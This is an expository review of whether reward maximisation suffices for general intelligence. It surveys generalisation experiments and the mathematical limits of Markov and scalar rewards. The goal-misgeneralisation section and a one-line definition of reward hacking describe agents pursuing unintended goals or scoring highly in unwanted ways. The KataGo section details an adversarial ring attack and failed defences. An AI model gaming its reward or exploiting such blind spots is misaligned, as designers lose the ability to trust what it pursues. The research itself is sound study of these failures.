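A numerical score can therefore guide a search to better reinforcement learning algorithms, including some that work in unfamiliar environments. This leaves much less reason to think that no reward can call for agent design. DiscoRL and RLDiscover still differ from Alexander's test, which requires the parent itself to learn from the reward. In RLDiscover, the score selects among programs that the language model could already write.

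Alexander also argues that a clever agent may find a way round any intermediate step, so nobody can be sure that a reward requires any of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. A pebble collector might benefit from designing other agents, for example, but it might not have to. An image classifier once learned to associate rulers with malignant tumours, so it could get answers right without learning what a tumour looks like. Similarly, a squirrel that buries its nuts where no other animal goes has no need to bluff. To show that a reward requires an ability, one would have to rule out every strategy that works without it, which a plausible story about one strategy can't do.

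### How much the environment contributes

If the same pebble reward were used on a simulated beach of a hundred squares, the agent would learn to walk between squares. The corporation, the quarry and the helpful strangers all come from the agent's environment. Roitblat objects that reward alone is not enough because the environment also plays a role. Lecture slides from McGill University based on Silver and colleagues suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title, and add that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough.

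Silver and colleagues largely accept this. Their hypothesis always referred to an agent acting in an environment, and they expect different environments to produce different kinds of intelligence. They deny only that intelligence depends on the details of the environment. A human brain develops differently in different cultures but acquires sophisticated abilities in all of them.

Conceding that breadth comes from the environment helps defenders answer the critics' original argument, because a designer can then write a simple, fixed reward and leave the world to supply the unforeseen situations. But the designer then needs a rich environment, and simulations of that kind are hard to build, while learning in the real world is slow and mistakes there can do harm. Zhou and colleagues doubt that a rich environment would be enough, because maximising an external reward doesn't guide an agent towards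 internal representations that it can reuse elsewhere. Silver and colleagues would answer that an agent in a sufficiently varied environment earns more reward by reusing such representations. Arguments about squirrels can't settle who is right, because that depends on what agents actually learn in varied environments.

### The precedent of evolution

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, a criterion that stayed the same for billions of years and included no requirement for language or mathematics. Sutton cites evolution, alongside AlphaZero, as an example of a simple goal producing complex results, and Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success can count as a reward signal.

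Alexander disagrees, because evolution doesn't reward organisms for what they do. Harmful mutations just tend to disappear and useful ones to spread. It is also hard to write down a reward that would have the same effect. Suppose a mutation makes animals more fertile but more vulnerable to heat. Its carriers might flourish for many generations until a heat wave killed them all, so a reward for each birth would have favoured a lineage that later died out. An accurate measure of fitness would have to depend on the fitness of the descendants, and there is no obvious way to rank twenty weak children against three strong ones.

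This is a good reason not to call evolution a reinforcement learning algorithm. It is a weaker objection to the point defenders need from the comparison, which is that selection by one unchanging standard can lead to general intelligence even though intelligence is not part of the standard.

Glukhov points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Both live in the same rich natural world as people, yet reproduce very well without brains. Silver and colleagues could reply that they count an agent's body as part of its environment, so an oak and a squirrel in the same forest face different problems. That reply saves the hypothesis but makes it less robust, because a rich world would then require intelligence only of agents whose senses and limbs let them benefit from it. It is unknown how often even those agents become generally intelligent,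 because humans are the only example available for study, as *What General Intelligence Requires* notes.

Evolution also took billions of years of variation and selection, and Roitblat notes that even millions of years in a cave would not guarantee that mice would evolve the bat's solutions. A designer could save time by using learning algorithms that improve faster than random mutation does, but we cannot use evolution to estimate how much.

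Individual animals also do not learn from their reproductive success. A squirrel can't learn where to bury nuts from the number of its grandchildren, because that information arrives too late, if it arrives at all. Animals instead evolved other rewards, such as relief from hunger and pain, that arrive within seconds. The neuroscientist and philosopher Patricia Churchland told TechTalks that attachment has a similar role in mammals and birds, which put themselves in great danger to protect their young. She suggested amending the hypothesis so that the reward covers "me-and-mine". Silver and colleagues likewise write that fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how it becomes an adult brain.

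The precedent therefore supports the approach of a designer who sets a simple criterion and has the resources to run a huge search for agents, where the search can also change the agents' built-in knowledge and their own rewards. It gives much less support to training one agent from scratch with the simple criterion as its reward.

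## Narrow and brittle agents: what the experiments show about the cause

Critics of designer-supplied rewards can point to many agents that mastered one game and failed when it changed slightly. Nearly all of these agents learned from an external reward and trained on a small range of situations, and either could be the cause. One way to find out is to keep the reward the same and widen the range of situations. If the agents become robust, narrow training was probably the cause, but if they stay brittle, the reward or the learning method becomes a more likely explanation.

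### Memorised levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) ran this experiment with CoinRun, a video game they designed for the purpose. A program generates the levels. The agent's character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

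Each agent practised for 256 million time steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. It then played new levels with no further training. Cobbe and colleagues tried two neural networks, a simple one with three layers and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels | Simple network, practised levels | Simple network, new levels |
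|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 95.7 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved almost all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. Training on more levels was enough to close the gap, with the same reward and the same amount of practice in every row. The choice of network also made a large difference, and it too is unrelated to where the reward comes from.

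Overfitting means learning the training examples instead of the pattern behind them. Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard remedies on agents trained on only 500 levels. The most effective was adding randomness, for example by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen move with a random one. A memorised sequence of moves is presumably little use once a random move interrupts it.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found the same pattern across the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark they built in the same way and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In another experiment, agents always met the levels in the same order, much as they do in the Atari games long used as a standard test. They became competent at the first several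 levels, but when the order was made random, it became clear that they had learned almost nothing about the game. Some of deep RL's early successes may therefore have come from memorization.

These experiments show that the reward does not cause this kind of overfitting, at least when the novelty is mild, since the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones. They also suggest that deep RL learns very inefficiently compared with people, who can usually manage the eleventh level of a game after playing ten.

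### A correct reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun's levels varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

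Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. It differs from an ordinary failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible, and from reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly in a way the designer didn't want. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores badly on a reward that was correct.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Either an agent pursuing some reward function produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a policy that isn't aiming at anything. Averaging over many possible reward functions gives the path's probability under the first explanation, p_agt(τ), and averaging over many possible devices gives its probability under the second, p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward on the test and p_agt(τ) is larger than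 p_dev(τ). In a small gridworld, a policy that walked to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being an agent by this method. A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the video games the researchers had to judge the goal by watching what the agent did.

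An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so its success rate can be misleading. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the performance gap between training levels and ordinary new ones, but the varied terrain did not teach it that the coin mattered.

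Rewarding the agent for touching the coin or for reaching the right-hand wall would have given it the same rewards on every training level. Training used only those rewards, so nothing in it indicated which goal the designer meant. The agent learned whichever goal was easier for its network and learning algorithm. A correct reward can therefore fail to determine which goal an agent learns.

In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, "find the yellow thing" and "find the line" had always led to the same place, so the reward had never favored one over the other.

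The ambiguity can produce different goals inside one agent. The CoinRun agent learned a policy and a separate value estimate. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin usually was. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the policy took the agent through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right and the value estimate to favour the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

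A reward from inside the agent would not remove this problem. Suppose an agent decided for itself to collect coins, and always found them at the right-hand end. Its experience would fit "go right" as well as "collect coins", so it could easily form the same habit.

Varying the training levels helps. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere. But the amount of variation needed differs from task to task. In a maze where the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

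The designer also has to know what to vary. In CoinRun the ambiguity is obvious once someone has pointed it out, but a rich environment contains many features that happen to coincide with reward. This is another form of the critics' claim that no designer can foresee every situation. The designer may have written a good reward and still not have foreseen which coincidences the agent would learn from.

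### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Go should be a much easier case, because the rules settle who has won and the program's opponents benefit from finding its weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, to beat it.

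The adversary started with random weights and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could feed positions into KataGo's network to predict its replies. After training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a level well above the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

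Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. It beat KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

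- **Practising the trick.** KataGo's developer added positions based on the ring attack to its training games. The new version never lost to the original adversary. But a retrained adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games, and another found a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. After the developer had added positions from both of these attacks, yet another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version.
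- **An arms race.** The researchers alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. A fresh adversary then won 81% of games, with less than 5% of the defender's computation. The defence was only partly a failure, because this adversary's success fell to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions per move.
- **A different network.** KataGo's network processes the board in small patches, which might have made large rings hard to recognise. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

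Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play by elimination, since the type of network has been largely ruled out. A program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never explore positions that neither copy would choose. They suggest testing this explanation by training against a varied population of opponents. None of their proposals changes the reward, because the reward for winning already penalises a lost ring.

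The failed defences cast doubt on the idea that variety cures brittleness. Putting 2% of the coins in random places was enough for CoinRun, but KataGo kept the same weakness in the arms race even though 18% of its training games were against an adversary. One difference is that a program drew CoinRun's test levels at random, while the Go adversaries searched for the positions that KataGo handled worst, and good average performance is little evidence of good performance in the worst case. Another is that KataGo's defences did not carry over well between rings of different shapes, although people find those differences trivial. That looks like a fault in how the network generalises, which more examples might or might not fix. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one known attack, so they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, but nobody had shown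 that it would.

### Billions of tasks with one reward rule

If narrow training causes narrow skill, varied training under a designer's reward should produce broader skill. DeepMind tested this on a large scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), using XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscapes and the games. Each task combined a world of ramps, floors and movable objects with a goal for every player and the policies of the other players.

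The goals are logical combinations of simple conditions, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing an opponent. For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else keep an opponent in view. It receives a reward of 1 at each step when its goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The agent gets the goal as an input, along with its view of the world, so a single policy can pursue different goals without retraining. This is called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning.

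The reward in XLand is therefore external and hand-written, but it isn't specific to one task. The designers wrote a rule that turns any combination of conditions into a reward, so they didn't have to list the goals.

Stooke and colleagues found that varied tasks alone were not enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a fixed mixture of tasks because most were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so their system kept choosing new tasks to suit the agent's current ability. It rejected a task if the agent already did well on it, if the agent did no better than random play, or if random play was good enough. Without this selection, scores on the agent's weaker tasks fell by about 65%.

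They trained five generations of agents, and the best agent of each generation helped teach the next. For the first two generations, they also changed the reward so that an agent that had satisfied its goal could earn more by undoing it, then by satisfying it again, and so on. This encouraged the agents to explore. The later generations used the ordinary reward.

The final agent earned some reward in every test task that was possible for a human, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never played. This is a weak standard, because satisfying the goal for one step out of 900 was enough to meet it. On a set of tasks that people had written by hand, the agent achieved at least 65% of the best possible return. About half an hour of extra training on a new task greatly improved its performance, while agents that started from scratch on the same task often failed completely.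 Zhou and colleagues had doubted that maximising an external reward would lead an agent to form knowledge it could reuse, and this result is evidence against that doubt, at least within XLand.

### Learning a new task in minutes

The XLand agent could not see its rewards, so it had to work out what to do from the goal alone. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, could learn from rewards during the test. Its developers added hidden rules to XLand that the agent has to discover by experiment (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For instance, when a yellow sphere and a black cube touch, they disappear and a purple cube takes their place.

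AdA was trained with meta-reinforcement learning, which means learning how to learn. The agent attempts each task several times in a row. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so it gets more reward if it uses the early attempts to find out how the task works. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and all further learning happens in the agent's memory.

AdA improved with repeated attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. The developers also compared it with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' over the first few attempts, although the players complained of lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores.

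The amount of variety mattered even at this scale. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greatest for the largest networks. The agents with the smaller pool had apparently overfitted to it. AdA also failed at a task people could solve that required using one object as a tool to move another. This situation rarely arises in XLand.

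XLand and AdA show that a designer's reward can produce broad skill if the tasks vary enough, so an external reward does not by itself make an agent narrow. But these agents are broad only compared with a Go program. All their tasks involve moving coloured shapes around rooms, and every goal uses a vocabulary that the designers chose. General intelligence requires competence in unforeseen situations, and a new combination of familiar parts is unforeseen only in a weak sense. Performance was still rising with the number of tasks, but nobody knows how far that trend continues, or how anyone could build a task generator as varied as the real world.

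### Rewards supplied after training

The critics assume that a designer fixes the reward before the agent starts to learn. Zero-shot reinforcement learning reverses this order. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) defines it as a setting where an agent must handle a new task or environment without practice. In the most common version, the agent first learns how its environment behaves, then receives a reward function and must act well immediately.

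One way to do this is with successor features, which predict what will happen under a policy separately from how much it will be worth. In the corridor of four cells, where A and D are the exits, the features could count steps, exits at A and exits at D. An agent in C that keeps going left will take two steps and exit at A, so its successor features are (2, 1, 0). If it goes right, they are (1, 0, 1).

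The agent can learn those numbers without knowing any rewards. Once the designer specifies −1 per step, 10 for A and 6 for D, the agent can calculate the value of each direction. Going left is worth 2 × (−1) + 10 = 8, and going right is worth −1 + 6 = 5. If the step reward changes to −5, the same numbers give 0 for left and 1 for right, so the agent switches to going right without new training. In general, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, φ · w, then the expected return is ψ · w, where ψ is the expected discounted sum of the features under a given policy.

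The corridor also shows two limitations. When each step earns +1, the best plan is to walk back and forth forever, but the agent has successor features for that plan only if it has already learned such a policy. If the designer rewards visits to B, the three features can't express that reward.

Forward-backward representations avoid the need to choose features by hand. They work as follows:

1. The agent considers a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers, z. For each one, it would like to know M(s, a, s′), which measures how often it will visit state s′ in the future if it takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. Later visits count for less, and M is scaled by how common s′ is in the training data.
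2. A table of M would be far too large, so the agent trains two networks, a forward network F and a backward network B, whose outputs multiply to approximate it: M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′).
3. The value of an action is the average, over the states s′ in the data, of M(s, a, s′) times the reward r(s′). Substituting the approximation gives F(s, a, z) multiplied by the average of B(s′) r(s′).
4. That average depends only on the reward function. When a new reward arrives, the agent computes the average from a sample of states and uses the result as z.
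5. It then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Training has already covered many values of z, so the agent can act at once.

Such an agent gets its reward from outside, but only after it has finished learning, so the reward can't have narrowed what it learned. The agent can still be brittle. Jeen found that forward-backward agents trained on small or poor datasets predicted high returns but earned low ones. In one demonstration, Jeen removed every leftward move from the data for a maze. The standard method overestimated the value of moves missing from the data and failed to reach either of two goals. A more cautious version, which assigns lower values to unfamiliar actions, reached both. The cause of this failure must lie in the data and the method, because training involved no task reward.

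### Generalist game agents

Agents like AdA learned everything from experience inside one simulator. More recent game agents usually start from a model that has already learned from text and images. Google DeepMind built the agent in *SIMA 2* (2025) on its Gemini model. The agent sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. Most of its gameplay data came from people, whose actions it learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for completing tasks that a program could check.

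In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players. Its developers also tested it in two games that were not part of this training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. In Minecraft, it completed some tasks in 26 of the 50 kinds tested, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who had never played the games also struggled, succeeding on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA.

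This is much more varied than moving shapes around XLand, but it is weaker evidence about rewards. SIMA 2's abilities come from a mixture of Gemini's earlier training, human examples and reinforcement learning, and its results in unfamiliar games don't show how much each contributed. Gemini's general knowledge was not enough by itself. Even in the games SIMA 2 had trained on, the version of Gemini it is based on succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks without gameplay training, and a larger version at 7.0%.

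A direct test of the critics' claim would give two agents the same experience and change only the source of the reward. These experiments instead varied the levels, opponents, tasks or data, and a designer supplied the reward in all of them. They can show that an external reward is compatible with broad skill, but they cannot rule out that an internal one would have worked better. An agent that chose its own goals might, for example, find the varied experience it needs without anyone building a task generator.

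SIMA 2 took a step in that direction in ASKA. One copy of Gemini proposed tasks that seemed achievable, another watched videos of the attempts and scored them from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on its own scored attempts. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent learned new skills this way without further human demonstrations. Nobody had to write a reward for each task, but the reward still came from outside the agent. The developers wrote the scoring instructions and adjusted them until the scores matched human preferences.

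## What a single number can and cannot express

In every experiment so far, somebody managed to write down a reward. The critics claim that no designer can write one that covers every situation an agent might face. People often write bad rewards in practice, but there is also a mathematical question of whether some goals have no adequate reward, even for a designer who makes no mistakes.

Whether a single number can express a designer's goal depends on what counts as an adequate reward. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since a designer could double every reward without changing which policies the agent prefers. Rewards have meaning only through how they rank policies, so a reward is adequate if it ranks policies as the designer would.

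### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who has a task in mind and has to convey it to an agent that maximises its return. They consider three forms the task could take:

- **Acceptable policies.** The designer divides all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward captures the task if the acceptable policies tie for the highest return.
- **A policy ordering.** The designer ranks policies, for instance as great, good or terrible, and the returns have to agree with the ranking.
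- **A trajectory ordering.** The designer ranks sequences of states and actions. One example is "Safely reach the goal in less than thirty steps", or failing that, reach a subgoal in less than twenty.

They then ask whether a Markov reward can capture every such task. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step (the current state, the action and the next state). A history-based reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that history-based rewards are hard to learn from.

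Abel and colleagues prove that each form of task includes cases that no Markov reward can capture. For example, a designer might want an agent on a grid to pick any direction and keep moving that way. No Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all the others.

### One tablet a day

Their proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, where the agent has to choose a different action in each state. A care robot could face a task with the same structure. It visits a patient every morning and evening, and either gives or withholds a tablet each time. The patient needs exactly one tablet a day, at either visit. The state records only whether it is morning or evening.

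Let m be the extra reward for giving a tablet in the morning instead of withholding it, and let e be the corresponding extra reward for the evening. The evening comes one step later, so its reward is multiplied by γ.

| Policy | Tablets a day | Acceptable? | Daily return, compared with giving none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give a tablet | 0 | no | 0 |
| Morning only | 1 | yes | m |
| Evening only | 1 | yes | γe |
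| Morning and evening | 2 | no | m + γe |

Both acceptable policies beat giving no dose only if m and γe are both positive. But then m + γe is larger than either, so the robot earns most by giving a double dose. If m and e are both zero, all four policies tie. No choice of m, e and γ puts both acceptable policies ahead of both unacceptable ones.

The designer could still get the patient treated by rewarding morning tablets and penalising evening ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy picks one definite action in each state. The designer can give 1 for that action and 0 for any other. An adequate reward therefore always exists if the task is just one desired way of behaving.

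Skalse and Abate nevertheless think the whole ranking matters, because agents in complicated environments rarely find the optimal policy. Suppose the robot misses a morning visit. Under the reward for morning tablets, it should then withhold the evening tablet too, so the patient gets no tablets all day. The optimal policy under this reward is correct, but the reward favours the wrong action after a mistake.

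### Giving the reward a memory

The right action in the evening depends on what happened in the morning, which the state doesn't record. The designer can fix this by adding to the state whether the patient has already had today's tablet. The reward can then be −1 for giving a second tablet, −1 for ending the day without one, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies now earn 0 and both unacceptable ones earn less. A robot that misses the morning visit also has a reason to give the tablet in the evening. The reward is still Markov, because the latest step now contains all the information needed to compute it.

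*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) applies the same remedy to a robot that should bring coffee only if somebody has asked for it and not yet received it. The paper's algorithms let an agent learn for itself what memory to add to its state. This memory is a finite-state machine, which switches between a limited number of conditions as events occur.

*Reward Machines* (2020) uses a similar machine to calculate the reward. A machine with one condition can produce any Markov reward, and machines with more conditions can also produce many rewards that depend on history. But a finite machine can't count without limit, so it can't base a reward on exactly how many times an agent has visited a place.

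The impossibility theorem therefore applies to a reward combined with a particular description of the state. A designer can express more tasks by adding facts to the description, but a person or an algorithm still has to find out which facts are missing.

### Calculating a reward automatically

Abel and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the environment is finite and fully known, an efficient algorithm can either find a Markov reward that captures the task or establish that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

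1. For each acceptable policy, the algorithm calculates how often the agent will take each action in each state, counting later occasions for less.
2. It does the same for the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. The requirements that acceptable policies tie with each other and beat the fringe are therefore linear equations and inequalities, with the rewards as the unknowns.
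4. A linear-programming solver, a standard tool for such systems, looks for the rewards that beat the fringe by the widest margin. If no positive margin is possible, no Markov reward captures the task.

The algorithm does not need to check the other unacceptable policies. Any of them can be improved one state at a time until it becomes optimal, and it must pass through the fringe on the way. Since the acceptable policies have higher value than those in the fringe, they also have higher value than the policies below it.

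Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on tasks defined as random sets of acceptable policies, in environments with a handful of states. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward that expressed them, and the proportion of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore exist beyond a few contrived examples, but the random sets may not resemble anything a person would want.

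The algorithm is efficient relative to the length of the task's description, which can be enormous. With four actions and only 20 states, there are about a trillion policies to rank. Bowling and colleagues also object that defining goals by behaviour leaves the agent little need for intelligence. If the designer already knows the acceptable policies, the agent only has to carry one out.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have an adequate reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This theorem is closer to the critics' concern, because a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may be unable to write one adequate reward, even with unlimited time and care.

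### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues define a goal by what should happen instead of how the agent should behave. A goal is a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles that lead to different histories. The environment isn't part of the goal and only determines which histories are possible. They prove that a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

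| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. | Pursue both justice and mercy, with no way to compare them. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | Prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options doesn't change which is better. | Drive as fast as possible while keeping average energy use below a limit. |
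| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | Never accept any loss of safety, however large the gain in speed. |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. | Give exactly one tablet a day, when the state records only the time of day. |

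The energy limit violates independence less obviously than the other examples do. Suppose a taxi may use at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Route A is slow and uses 10 units, while route B is fast and uses 12, so the taxi should take A. Now suppose that half of all trips use a third route that needs only 4 units. Taking A for the other half gives an average of 7, and taking B gives 8. Both averages are within the limit, so the taxi should now take B, which is faster.

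The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that each history has a utility such that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher average utility. This is enough to define a reward that depends on the history. At each step, the designer gives the agent the change in utility, and the changes add up to the utility of the whole history. But the agent or designer might need a perfect memory of the past to calculate this reward.

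Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for that memory. If t is the first step and h is everything that follows, it allows the utility to split into two parts:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here r(t) is a Markov reward and γ(t) is a discount rate that can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have also published the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

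The tablet task breaks the axiom because the morning's action reverses the preference about the evening. It is better to give an evening tablet if the patient had none in the morning, and better to withhold it otherwise. Multiplying a preference by a positive factor can weaken it but cannot reverse it. Once the state includes whether the patient has already had a tablet, giving a first tablet and giving a second are different steps, and the conflict disappears.

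Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem both to an agent's own goals and to a designer's goals for an agent. An agent's own goals are preferences about what it observes, so it could calculate the reward itself, while a designer's goals are preferences about what the designer observes, which may include things the agent never sees. The same axioms apply to both, so a care robot that chose its own goal of giving one tablet a day could not express it with a Markov reward any more than its designer could. The designer might even have an advantage, because a designer who sees and remembers more than the robot does can base the reward on facts missing from the robot's state.

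### One number for several objectives

Vamplew and colleagues argue that intelligent agents usually have several conflicting objectives. They recommend a vector reward, which has a separate number for each objective, over a scalar reward, which is a single number. Silver and colleagues had already addressed this in their article on the reward-is-enough hypothesis, where they wrote that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

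Designers often combine several goals into one number. Hopper, a simulated benchmark robot, receives 1.5 times its forward speed, plus a small term for the effort of its movements and a bonus for not falling, according to *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

A weighted sum works if the designer is willing to trade the objectives against each other at a constant rate. Suppose a care robot looks after two patients. If it spends the whole day with one, that patient gets 10 units of benefit and the other none. If it divides its time, each gets 4, because walking back and forth takes time. With a weight of w on the first patient and 1 − w on the second, the one-sided policies score 10w and 10(1 − w), and at least one of these is 5 or more. Dividing the day scores 4 whatever the weights, so no weighted sum will rank it first, although many people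 would consider it the best of the three.

The robot could also toss a coin each morning to decide which patient to visit, giving both an average benefit of 5. Whether this is fair depends on when the designer combines the objectives, and *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two standard methods on this basis. Suppose the designer wants the worse-off patient to do as well as possible. If the designer averages each patient's benefit over many days and then takes the lower average, the coin toss scores 5. If the designer takes the lower benefit each day and then averages, it scores 0, because one patient is neglected every day.

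Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way as a rule for combining several expected returns only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards also gives that ranking. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goals of helping the worst-served objective, meeting as many targets as possible, or maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum. It also cannot express strict priorities, where a lower-priority objective matters only to break ties.

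Defenders of scalar rewards could answer that some of these goals are unreasonable. A taxi that never gave up any safety for speed might never make a trip, since every trip carries some risk. This is a reasonable objection to strict priorities, but fairness between patients and limits on energy use are harder to dismiss.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards help an agent adapt. An agent that sees each objective separately can learn policies for many possible trade-offs and switch between them as soon as priorities change, much as an agent with successor features can. It would have no basis for doing this if it saw only the total. This is a good reason to give agents more informative rewards, but a designer can supply a vector as easily as a single number.

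Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less convincing. They point out that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, and that the brain values food more highly when an animal is hungry. But a scalar reward can also change with hunger if the animal's internal state is one of its inputs, as in Barto's example of thirst. They also accept that a scalar reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, learn by imitation and develop a language, though not one as complex as human language.

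### Caution about risk

Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble averages 5.5, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses it, but a cautious designer might want the reliable 5.

Economists model caution with a utility that rises ever more slowly as the amount grows, such as the square root. A certain gain of 5 then has a utility of about 2.24, while an even chance of 11 or nothing has an expected utility of about 1.66, so the reliable policy now scores higher. For a single choice, the designer can use these square roots as rewards. Over several choices the method fails, because the square roots of two separate gains of 5 add up to about 4.47, whereas the square root of the total, 10, is about 3.16.

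Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the standard risk-averse utilities of the total return across all possible trajectories, at least when the discount factor γ is 0.5 or more, as it almost always is. Silver and colleagues had said that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, which is true if the state includes the running total. For example, if the utility is the square root of total payments and there is no discounting, the reward for each payment can be the amount by which it raises that square root.

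### What the agent could have done

A designer might also tell a robot that it must always be able to return to where it started. The robot need not go back, so whether it obeys depends on what it could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call this a modal task.

A designer who knows the building can list the doors that lock behind the robot and penalise it for going through them, but the list would be wrong in another building. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in any particular environment, but that no single ordinary reward works for it in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

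Such tasks could be useful for a robot that trains in a simulation. If the simulation underestimates danger, it may be safer to tell the robot to avoid places from which an accident could easily happen than to tell it only to avoid accidents.

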